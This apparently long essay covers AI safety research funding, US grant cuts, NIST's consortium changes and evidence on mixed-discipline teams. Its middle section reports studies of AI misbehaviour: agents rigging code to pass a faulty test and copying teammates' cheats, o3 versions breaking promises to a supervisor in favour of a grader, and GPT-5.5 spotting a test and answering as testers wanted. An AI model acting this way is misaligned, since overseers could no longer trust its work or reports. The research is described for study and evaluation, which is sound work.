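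- The agencies had cut some grants because they seemed to favour DEI or environmental justice. The court held that this probably violated the constitutional right to free speech, and it kept the order to restore them.
- The agencies had cut others by form letter, without explaining what was wrong with the particular project. The court treated this complaint as a dispute over a contract, which the original judge probably had no power to hear, and it reversed that part of the order.

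Under this distinction, researchers studying racial bias in the claims sorter could get their grant restored if officials had cancelled it for its viewpoint. Researchers studying how to stop forged documents from fooling the sorter would have had a weaker case if a form letter had ended their grant, because their work expresses no viewpoint on diversity.

On 16 November 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026). LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) puts the restored grants at roughly $1 billion. Feldesman's *Ninth Circuit Orders Reinstatement of Federal Research Grants* (2026) gives about $324 million, probably because it covers only the first three agencies and researchers later added others to the case.

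The case protects only University of California researchers, so it doesn't help Fiesler in Colorado. *Stuck in limbo* (The Daily Northwestern, 2025) describes a team at Northwestern University in Illinois that was looking for private money in December 2025, after NSF had cancelled its $500,000 pilot study and returned its application for a larger grant without reviewing it. *Federal Judge Rules Trump Administration Can Not Terminate Billions in Federal Grants* (Gillies, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge in Massachusetts blocked the administration from ending billions of dollars in federal grants just because its priorities had changed. That principle could help researchers in other states.

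Even so, Scott (2026), in *NSF grant data update*, calculated in June that NSF grants with $762 million unspent were still cancelled. Ross (2026), in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*, adds that new grants had "slowed to a trickle". NSF had also suspended 18 grants at Berkeley that April, alleging that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none. NSF had already cancelled two of the 18 grants once and restored them under the court order.

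Some research on AI and society has continued. In September 2025 NSF began funding a three-year, $399,999 New York University project that brings responsibility into AI and robotics teaching. A University of Maryland-led institute that studies trustworthy AI in law and society has a $20 million NSF award. Ventsias (2026) reports that in August the institute gave just over $515,000 to five mixed teams, including one measuring how people express trust in AI and another helping local governments with AI policy.

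### The NIST consortium

NSF paid researchers, whereas NIST asked organisations to contribute their own time and resources. NIST's US AI Safety Institute launched its consortium in February 2024. Members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, along with universities, charities and state and local governments. To join, an organisation described the expertise, data or software it could offer and signed a cooperative research and development agreement. Under this kind of contract, a federal laboratory can share staff and equipment with outside partners but cannot legally give them money. A claimants' charity could therefore join on the same terms as Google, but it would have to pay the wages of anyone it sent.

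The consortium had five working groups, which covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, evaluation of models' capabilities, red-teaming (trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), and safety and security. These subjects came largely from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Members came from many kinds of organisation and could suggest methods and comment on drafts, but the White House and NIST had already settled most of the agenda.

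NIST published guidance under its own name, which makes the consortium's contribution hard to identify. Its profile of generative AI risks, published in July 2024, also drew on an earlier public working group. The profile lists 12 risks, including people's tendency to rely too much on an AI system. Later publications covered how to label and detect AI-generated content and how developers can prevent the misuse of powerful models.

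Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In March 2025, WIRED reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills NIST wanted. The revised agreement also asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". NIST also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin. A researcher who worked with the institute told WIRED anonymously that ordinary users could suffer if nobody checked algorithms for discrimination.

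The administration's concern is legitimate, since a chatbot that millions of people consult could push them towards its developer's politics. But the revised agreement replaced one social question with another, because testing for political bias is also social research. Somebody has to decide what a neutral answer about abortion would look like, and then find people of different political views to rate the answers.

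In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Britain had renamed its own institute and dropped bias from its remit four months earlier. CAISI kept the task of testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, through voluntary agreements with companies. It also evaluates foreign models, and when it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September, it measured how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. This is similar to the misinformation research that NSF had stopped funding, except that the claims came from a foreign state.

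### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Several of its recommendations concern research on AI safety or on AI's social effects:

- The defence research agency DARPA should lead a programme on understanding how AI systems work, controlling them and making them robust to attack, with help from CAISI and NSF.
- NIST should convene its "AI Consortium" to develop better ways of measuring AI.
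- The Department of Labor should set up a research hub to study AI's effects on jobs.
- NIST should consider a formal standard for detecting deepfakes in legal evidence.
- NIST should remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks.

The DARPA programme would do the kind of technical safety research that many alignment researchers want. The jobs hub would do social research, and the deepfake standard addresses the same problem as Canada's network on court evidence. Three months earlier, NSF had cancelled grants for helping people to recognise deepfakes. The government apparently considered such work a danger to free speech when it concerned public debate, but a useful protection in trials.

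The plan set no budgets for these recommendations and left more detailed priorities to a future national strategy for AI research. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to build a computing platform for AI-assisted science. Its main aim is faster discovery, so it does not fill the gap. The plan's wording implies that the consortium still existed in July 2025 under its shorter name, but it is unclear how active its working groups are now.

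### Was social research more exposed?

Social research was more exposed than technical research to cuts aimed at particular subjects. NSF cancelled a disproportionate number of social science grants, NIST dropped fairness from its consortium's agreement, and the Action Plan promoted research on controlling AI models. Technical researchers could also relabel their work more easily. Someone who tests whether forged documents fool the claims sorter can call the work "safety" under one government and "security" under the next, whereas a new title would not hide the subject of a study on whether the sorter treats ethnic minorities unfairly.

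The cuts followed the subject of the research rather than the researcher's discipline. Wustrow is an engineer, and computer scientists lost grants for work on bias, but an economist studying AI and employment might have found more federal interest than before. Tarar and colleagues flagged 68 per cent of all cancelled grants, and 57 per cent of those in computer science, as related to DEI. They used keywords, so these figures don't prove why NSF cancelled any particular grant.

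A shortage of new grants hurts social and technical research equally, and both were also at risk when the government acted against whole universities. In the summer of 2025 NSF suspended grants across the University of California, Los Angeles, including the mathematician Terence Tao's, until a judge in *Thakur v. Trump* (2025) ordered it to restore the funding. The Berkeley suspensions of 2026 also covered a wide range of subjects.

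Mixed teams may face an extra risk, since the technical half of a project can lose its funding because of the social half. ReDDDoT's 2024 rules encouraged engineers to describe the disadvantaged communities they would work with, and an official later looking for DEI work could easily find those descriptions. This risk is a poor reason for engineers to avoid sociologists, but funders could respond to it by giving joint projects more secure funding.

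A law can give funding some security, as it did for ELSI's share of the genome budget. NSF could also cite an act of Congress in support of ReDDDoT, but its call for proposals made the planned $16 million "subject to availability of funds". Foundations could also keep their half of a joint programme's money in a separate account and pay researchers directly, as Humanity AI's backers do with their grants. If the government then cancelled its half, the researchers would still have enough money to finish at least part of the work.

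## Four safety studies and what their methods could show

Rules about subjects and disciplines determine who can apply for public money, but whether a study can answer its question depends on its method, as four recent studies show. Two put AI models in front of members of the public, one put AI agents into teams, and one retrained a model to find out why it behaved as it did.

### Medical advice that users could not use

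Almost a third of American adults asked a chatbot for health information in the past year, according to a poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026). AI models do very well on medical licensing exams, so a health service might expect them to help patients decide whether to see a doctor. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether they do in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

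The Oxford-led team included doctors, engineers and internet researchers. Its joint supervisor, Adam Mahdi, is a mathematician, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. British public funders supported some of the authors. Other support came from the Royal Society, a German foundation, the AI consortium MLCommons and Prolific, the company that recruited the participants.

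Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider. Participants then worked through one or two scenarios using GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The control group and the three model groups each gave 600 responses.

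The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right response in 56.3 per cent. A health service that saw only these scores might expect patients using a chatbot to do equally well.

| Per 1,000 responses | Predicted from the models' scores | People with a chatbot | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 949 | Fewer than 345 | At most about 480 |
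| Chose the right response | 563 | Fewer than 442 | No significant difference |

The control group's figure of 480 is an estimate. Bean and colleagues report that the group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The chatbot users' rate was 34.5 per cent, which means odds of 0.345/0.655, or 0.527. Multiplying by 1.76 gives odds of 0.927 for the control group, which is equivalent to a rate of about 48 per cent, or 480 in 1,000.

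The health service would therefore have overestimated the share of people who could name a relevant condition by at least 60 percentage points. It would have expected chatbots to raise that share by at least 47 points compared with people's usual methods, but they lowered it by about 13.

Part of the 60-point gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed was right, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances than a person who listed one or two. But the same scoring applied to everyone in the trial, so it can't easily explain why the chatbot users did worse than the control group.

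In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of cases, 26 percentage points fewer than when they had the full scenario. Users' answers included a relevant condition even less often, by at least another 34 points. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 users had left out important information in their first message. The models also mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and users were not very good at telling them apart.

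In a scenario involving a bleed around the brain, two people described the headache to GPT-4o in similar words, but only one mentioned that it had come on suddenly. GPT-4o recommended emergency care to that person and lying down in a dark room to the other.

Two cheaper tests failed to predict these problems. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the matching scenario right. In the second test, the researchers replaced the participants with an AI model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, but did poorly on different scenarios from real people.

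The participants imagined their symptoms, and someone in real pain might take more care, or might panic. All the scenarios concerned common conditions. Bean and colleagues recommend testing health chatbots with real users before release, but it is unclear whether any company has started doing so because of the trial.

Other researchers have taken up the argument. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites the trial and objects that most tests start from a ready-made case, even though patients first have to work out what to tell the model. Some researchers still use simulated patients, for example in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), which evaluates a tool for emergency patients.

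### What makes a chatbot persuasive

An exam score can measure medical knowledge, but persuasion is harder to test without people because it is a change in what somebody thinks. The UK AI Security Institute studied persuasion with psychologists and other researchers at Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford, MIT and Cornell. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, funded the work.

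*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models instructed to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

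A typical conversation moved people by about nine points. The researchers assigned models and instructions at random, so they could estimate how much changing either one added to this effect.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Training the model with ten times the computing power | 1.6 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o of the same size | 3.5 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models only) | 2.3 |
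| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

In these experiments, how developers had trained the model and what it was told to do affected persuasion much more than tailoring messages to each person, which is how many people fear AI will persuade voters. A regulator that restricted only the use of personal data would leave most of the effect unaddressed.

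The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. But these models were less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining all the most effective methods could shift people's views by 15.9 points, with 30 per cent of the claims inaccurate.

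The evidence that facts persuade people is a little weaker than the evidence that the instruction works, because the researchers randomised the instruction but not the number of claims. A model told to use facts may also sound more confident. The researchers tested whether lies help by telling one model to make things up. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the inaccuracy looks like a by-product.

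It is also uncertain how much this matters in an election. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained, or three to four of the original nine points. The participants were paid volunteers, and few people may otherwise choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a machine. It is unclear whether developers or regulators have changed anything in response.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

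AI agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads between them. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents and no human participants. Each experiment was preregistered, meaning that Vaid fixed its design and analysis in advance.

Vaid is the only author. Vaid's 2024 CV lists a doctorate in communication with a focus on media psychology. Harvard Business School paid for the research. Vaid owns part of a start-up that simulates companies with many AI agents, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

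Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which was wrong. For example, the test might expect 13 when the right answer was 12. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that gave 13 in that one case, which its instructions forbade.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Testing this model's agents only on their own would therefore have greatly underestimated how often they could cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

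The design draws on social psychologists' finding that people are more likely to break a rule when they see others break it and see the group approve. Vaid separated the two influences by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. When agents were also told, in one added line, that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw those cheats also cheated.

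It is less certain whether agents follow group norms as people do. When every honest solution fails, a teammate's cheat also gives an agent an example of code that works. Among lone agents, seeing a working cheat raised the number of cheaters from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and adding the name of an accepted teammate made no difference. Of 68 other lone agents, 30 cheated after reading only that the system accepted any code that passed the tests. Psychology was a useful source of comparisons, but the results can be explained without assuming that agents have anything like human social instincts.

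Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

All the tasks were programming problems, and four fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted, so the contagion is strong but not universal. Vaid advises companies to accept agents' code only after it passes hidden tests. The paper is two weeks old, too recent to have had much effect.

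### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

None of these methods can show why a model behaves well. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's output and training strengthens the behaviour that scores highly. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so nobody can tell them apart by watching what they do.

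Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They are AI researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, and they name no outside funder. Their method has four steps:

1. Make two copies of the same model.
2. Train the first copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty.
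3. Train the second copy on documents in which the grader wants honesty and the leaders want the task finished.
4. Ask both copies to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then give them a task that they can finish only by using it.

A model should break the promise more often in the second copy if it follows its developers, and more often in the first if it follows the grader. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run. The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time in the first copy and 24 per cent in the second. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The gap in the grader's favour had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

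The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's. If they described only the grader's preferences, a well-meaning model might treat them as its developers' preferences too.

The researchers also used harmless habits, such as whether a model writes single or double quotation marks in its code. They measured these gaps in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a habit that is already very common can rise by only a few percentage points. On this scale, a rise from 98 to 99 per cent (0.70) is larger than a rise from 50 to 60 per cent (0.41). Later versions from the training run increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and fictional European law. The gap changed much less when the documents set any two of the other parties against each other.

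No study of users could have found this. Even a very large survey might count broken promises, but it couldn't show whether the model would keep its promises if it had learned something different about the grader. The research also needed unfinished versions of o3, which only OpenAI could supply. Outsiders can still use the method on models anyone can download, and Højmark and colleagues also did so.

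They first checked the method on models they had trained to please one party. The method usually identified the right party, but for a model trained to please users, its results leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The o3 results come from one training run without safety training, so they don't describe the o3 that the public used. Højmark and colleagues want companies to check for this problem throughout training, but it is unclear whether any now does so routinely.

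### Do studies of people date too quickly?

Developers can object that studies with people are slow, and that companies replace the models before the results appear. The last conversation in the medical trial, for example, took place in October 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published the study 16 months later, in February 2026. By then OpenAI had launched a new product, ChatGPT Health. Other researchers tested that product on written cases, without any users, and published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* less than seven weeks after the launch. They found that the product underestimated the urgency of 52 per cent of serious emergencies, as reported in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026).

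Bean and colleagues collected all their data in under eight weeks, though, and the rest of the 16 months went on analysis, writing and the journal's publication process. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* came out as a preprint in July 2025, about two months after the cutoff date its researchers used to decide which models were the most advanced. A funder could save a lot of time by requiring early publication.

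The quick test of ChatGPT Health showed what the product advises when it has a complete description of the case, but not whether patients would give it one or follow its advice.

A better reply to the objection is that some findings are about people, who change more slowly than models. The persuasion results fit earlier research on human persuasion, where new information also changed minds. Hackenburg and colleagues inferred that AI might one day beat even expert human persuaders because it can produce facts so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that it does beat them.

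This reply only partly works, because a lasting fact about people can have different effects with a different model. People in the medical trial left out symptoms, and they will probably keep doing so, but a newer model might ask better questions. Suppose those questions led it to mention a relevant condition in 95 per cent of conversations instead of 69. Users in the trial named a relevant condition about half as often as the models mentioned one. If that ratio stayed the same, about 48 per cent of users would name one, roughly the same as in the control group, which had no chatbot.

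The ratio might also improve, for instance if the model gave one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. Only a new trial could show whether it does, and nobody seems to have repeated the trial with newer models. The scenarios and data are public, so a repeat would be fairly easy to set up. However, newer models may have seen the scenarios in training, so researchers would need new scenarios to measure how well the models do alone.

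Technical studies also go out of date. Højmark and colleagues found that when a simpler version of their test stated the conflict openly in the prompt, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and chose the answer it thought the testers wanted. A reader of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the version of the study on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the invented documents work only because models haven't yet learned to be suspicious of them. Vaid's comparison of models may not last either, since another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

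The exact figures from all four studies will probably be out of date soon. It will still be true that two models can behave identically for different reasons, and most likely that patients leave out symptoms. A funder worried about results going out of date should ask which part of a result it needs to last, and pay to have the rest repeated.

### Starting from the question

These studies are a good argument for choosing the question first and the method second. The welfare agency with the claims sorter might have three questions:

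- Do claimants send the right documents after they read the sorter's letter? The agency has to watch real claimants, because a model playing a claimant may understand letters that people don't.
- If one AI agent takes a shortcut with a claim, do the agents that handle later claims copy it? Researchers have to run several agents with a shared record, because an agent may behave well alone.
- Does the sorter treat claimants fairly only because it has learned that auditors reward fairness? Researchers have to change what it has learned about the auditors and see whether its decisions change.

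Adding people from other disciplines would help with these questions only if they also changed the method.

Quick tests on models are often enough to find a fault, so starting from the question doesn't always mean paying for the most elaborate study. If a health chatbot underestimates half of all emergencies even when given a complete description, its developer has a problem to fix before anyone recruits 1,300 people to test it. A good result is harder to interpret, because the model may still fail once real users, other agents or a different grader are involved. It therefore makes sense to run the cheap test first and the expensive one only on models that pass.

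Choosing the method to fit the question works only if somebody has already asked for a wide enough range of questions. Researchers tend to ask questions that their own methods can answer, and reviewers may favour methods they know, as perhaps happened in Canada's reserved call.

Four hand-picked examples can show that some safety questions need a particular method, but not that mixed-discipline teams do better on average, because none was compared with a similar project by a different kind of team. Mixed teams ran the two studies with human participants, but a single researcher ran the experiments on cheating. AI researchers measured the effect of the grader, and their paper identifies no social scientists on the team. A funder can still use the examples when reading proposals, by asking each applicant to name the cheapest test that might answer the question and explain what that test would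 miss.

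## Whether mixed-discipline teams produce more useful research

To find out whether mixed-discipline teams do better on average, researchers have to compare many projects and decide what "better" means. In most such comparisons, which come from outside AI safety, work across disciplines seems to receive fewer grants and produce fewer papers, but those papers often attract more citations. No study seems to have measured whether such work prevents more harm.

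### What "useful" could mean

Suppose two teams study the claims sorter. The first publishes a test of its accuracy, and 900 papers cite it. The second finds that caseworkers have stopped checking the sorter's decisions. Only three papers cite the second study, but the agency redesigns its screens in response and wrongly refuses 50 fewer people a week. Measured by citations, the first study is 300 times as useful, although most claimants would consider the second more useful.

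| Meaning of "useful" | What one can count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Later papers that cite the work | Researchers also cite papers to criticise them or to please reviewers |
| Novelty | Unusual combinations of sources | Mixed work scores highly almost by definition |
| Use in policy | Mentions in government documents | Officials may cite a study to support a decision they have already made |
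| Adoption by developers | Changes to models, tests or products | Companies rarely say which study led to a change |
| Harm prevented | Fewer injuries, frauds or wrong refusals | Nobody sees what would have happened without the research |

Most of the evidence relies on citations because they are the easiest measure to count, but they are hard to compare between fields. *Research Collaborations Within and Across Disciplines in NIH-Funded Atlas Programs* (2026), a study of American programmes that map human cells and tissues, therefore uses a ratio. A score of 3 means that a paper received three times as many citations a year as other papers in its field. But a paper by a sociologist and an engineer has no obvious field, and 20 citations a year might look outstanding in one of their fields and ordinary in the other.

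Novelty is also a poor measure of usefulness. If researchers judge novelty by unusual combinations in a paper's reference list, a team that cites both case law and computer science will score highly regardless of what it found.

A safety budget exists to prevent harm, and funders can sometimes measure whether research has done so. The agency could give the redesigned screens to half of its offices first and compare the number of wrong refusals in the two groups. Nobody can run such a trial for a theory of deception in future models, even if it one day helps to avert a disaster. A funder that counted only measured reductions in harm would therefore favour research on present systems, whichever disciplines carried it out.

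### What AI safety researchers value and what they do

The survey by Bo and colleagues is about human research, which they define as any study that collects data directly from people, such as through interviews, experiments or fieldwork. A technical group can do this without a social scientist, so human research is not the same as mixed-discipline work. But many technical researchers would need help with it, and the survey shows how willing they are to seek it.

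Most of the 93 participants came from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings technical and social researchers together. The sample included 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers, 25 specialists in governance and ten in philosophy or ethical theory. Only seven people worked in industry. Bo and colleagues also interviewed 17 of the participants.

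Participants rated how often they did various kinds of human research and how much they would like to include them in their work. In every discipline, the second rating was higher for every kind of human research. The only clear preference was for studies in real settings over studies in a laboratory. These ratings show an unmet wish, but a researcher who says in a survey that they would like to spend a year observing caseworkers may still choose to use a benchmark when planning a project.

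Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, how useful different methods would be against four risks. For serious risks that already exist, such as biased decisions, sociotechnical researchers rated human methods 0.74 points above other methods. Technical researchers in this sample also preferred human methods, but by only about 0.42 points. For serious future risks, such as human extinction, the preference would be about 0.41 points among sociotechnical researchers and 0.09 among technical researchers, assuming that the effects in the statistical model add up.

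Technical researchers reported collaborating significantly less with other areas than sociotechnical or governance researchers did, although 77 of the 93 participants identified with more than one area. The interviews suggest some reasons. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks, was quietly fitting social questions into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. Another participant, a theorist, avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to take her less seriously as a woman if she did them.

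Across the whole sample, lack of time was the biggest obstacle to human research, followed by lack of money. One interviewee had fully planned a neuroscience study of how people work with AI, but lost a major grant and could not find the $300,000 the study would cost. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

At those prices, one human study costs as much as 300 computational papers. But each figure comes from a single person, and the lower one presumably leaves out salaries. A survey of online volunteers would also cost far less than a neuroscience study. Bo and colleagues reasonably advise funders to allow for the higher cost of human research.

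They also warn against "human-washing", in which researchers include people superficially to make a study look valid. For example, the company that sells the claims sorter might let five managers try it for ten minutes and then advertise it as "tested with users". Requiring every safety project to include human participants could encourage this, especially if the researchers have no training in such work. Some interviewees thought existing trials of people using AI were badly designed. Requiring a social scientist carries a similar risk, because a team can add a name to its application without changing its plans.

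Bo and colleagues found agreement on the value of human research, but that agreement is probably weaker in the field as a whole. People who attend a conference on both safety and ethics are likely to be interested in both, and the interviewees volunteered. Bo and colleagues all do human research themselves. They think that they missed many of the strongest sceptics, and that the real divide between disciplines is therefore wider than the one they measured.

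### How rarely safety and ethics research meet

Publication data, unlike survey results, do not depend on who chooses to respond. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. Only 609 of these (9.5 per cent) contained keywords from both fields.

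They then drew a network in which two researchers are linked if they have written a paper together. About 83 per cent of the links joined people of the same type. Of the possible pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent were connected within five links, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random.

Roytburg and Miller argue that the connection between safety and ethics research is fragile, because the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figure was still 86.4 per cent when they shuffled the field labels. It mostly reflects a few people in the network having a great many co-authors. The divide is real, but 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers in the collection had used keywords from both fields.

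The content of safety research is heavily technical. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers found by November 2023. The largest group developed and tested algorithms, and the most common concern was how models handle noisy or unusual data. But the review excluded papers whose findings applied only to one use of AI. That might have ruled out a study of caseworkers in a benefits office, however good it was, so the review probably understates the amount of social research.

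The same two researchers tried to measure contact between the fields more directly in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had an AI model score each paper on how seriously it discussed the other field's positions and on how far it combined the concerns of both fields. The model gave 95.4 per cent of the papers low scores on both measures, and only 59 papers scored highly on both.

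The researchers checked 272 of the model's judgements themselves. At first their agreement with it was only moderate, at 0.48 for the first score and 0.38 for the second, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check. The conclusion that serious contact is rare would probably hold even if the model made many errors, but the exact number of papers with serious contact might be wrong.

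The 59 papers dealt disproportionately with human values, for example by using a model-training method to study whose moral views a model should follow. None dealt with protecting models against attack, a subject of about a fifth of the papers that kept to their own field. This may be a missed opportunity. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* cites evidence that methods for making a model's language less toxic can also bias it against marginalised groups, so a team that measured only toxicity would count such a method as a success despite the bias.

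However, none of these studies shows how common mixed-discipline teams are, because they classify papers by content rather than by the researchers' disciplines. A paper on biased sentencing by a lawyer and a computer scientist would count as AI ethics, while one by two computer scientists that mentions both fairness and loss of control would count as mixed. A paper by doctors and engineers who tested medical chatbots on the public would count as disengaged if it never discussed AI ethics as a field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the effect of researchers' disciplines as an open question.

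Mixed-discipline research may be rare because universities and reviewers discourage it, or because most problems in either field don't need it, so its rarity doesn't show that it is undervalued.

### Grants, papers and citations

Studies of science in general have larger samples and measure actual outcomes. The best evidence on grants comes from Australia. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals, funded or not, submitted to a national grant programme between 2010 and 2014.

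Applicants to the programme choose from 1,238 research fields and state what percentage of the project belongs to each. Bromham and colleagues turned these percentages into a score from 0 to 1 with a formula ecologists use to measure biodiversity. A project in a single field scores 0, and an even split between very different fields scores close to 1. Work shared by biologists and artists therefore scores higher than work shared by biochemists and geneticists.

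If *x* is this score, their estimate of the chance of winning a grant is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403*x*)).

The chance falls from 20.5 per cent at *x* = 0 to 14.7 per cent at *x* = 1, a drop of more than a quarter. The pattern held in nearly every field and remained when the researchers allowed for the applicants' universities.

The reason is less clear. Reviewers may not have understood the parts of a proposal outside their own field, or the mixed proposals may have been worse on average. Bromham and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart, because they had no independent measure of quality. They also scored each proposal on its mix of subjects, not its mix of people. One researcher can propose a project that spans several fields, and the number of lead investigators had almost no connection with that score. Proposals with more lead investigators did slightly better.

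*Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2015), a draft of an article published in 2017, provides the fullest evidence on what happens after a project starts. It covers almost 900 scientists at American research centres and about 32,000 of their papers. It measures the range of fields in each paper's reference list, giving more weight to fields that are far apart. Scientists whose work crossed more fields published fewer papers but received more citations. Their citations also varied more, so Leahey and colleagues call such research "high-risk, high-reward".

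Whether this is a good bargain depends on the size of the two effects. Suppose a scientist who stays in one field publishes ten papers with 20 citations each, and another who crosses fields publishes eight with 27 each. The second scientist has more citations in total, 216 against 200, but has produced two fewer papers. If she received only 24 citations for each, she would be behind on both counts. (These numbers are invented.)

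*Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (Leahey, 2017) describes the search for the cause of the lower output. Journal reviewers did not seem to be responsible, since papers that crossed fields did not spend longer under review. Among draft papers posted online, those that journals eventually published also crossed more fields than those that stayed unpublished.

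The delay seems to arise earlier, while people are learning each other's concepts and planning the work. In a small survey, members of mixed teams reported more trouble producing ideas and communicating clearly. The loss of output was smaller for scientists who kept working with the same people. Scientists who published separate papers in different fields, rather than combining the fields in one paper, were more productive than average.

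These findings give funders reason to be cautious about short grants. A new mixed team may spend much of a one-year project learning to work together, and the funder may lose the benefit if the team then breaks up. Interdisciplinary work may also harm junior researchers' careers. *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (2025) examines this problem.

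Bromham and colleagues describe earlier results on citations and other scholarly impact as mixed, with some studies finding greater benefits and others no sign of higher impact. Two more recent studies of particular fields found more citations. *Advancement of Circular Economy Through Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025), which looked at research on reusing and recycling materials, classified teams by their members' disciplines, the comparison most relevant to a funder of mixed teams. Papers by mixed teams tended to receive more citations, regardless of the number of authors. In the American cell-mapping programmes, papers from collaborations between groups received more citations in each of their first five years than papers from single projects, although collaborating groups sometimes work in the same discipline.

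There is less evidence on policy. A study by Hu, Huang and Bu, cited in *Journal Publications in Medicine* (2025), reports that interdisciplinary research on Covid-19 attracted more attention in policy documents. A mention in a policy document is better evidence of use than a journal citation, but an official can cite a study without following it. The pandemic was also unusual because governments had to make decisions about hospitals, schools and borders at the same time. Research that covered several of these subjects may have been easier to use than interdisciplinary research would be in a narrow dispute, such as how to test an AI model for deception.

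| Study | What it treats as mixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bromham and colleagues | The fields that applicants name | A lower chance of a grant |
| Leahey and colleagues | The fields in a paper's reference list | Fewer papers, more citations |
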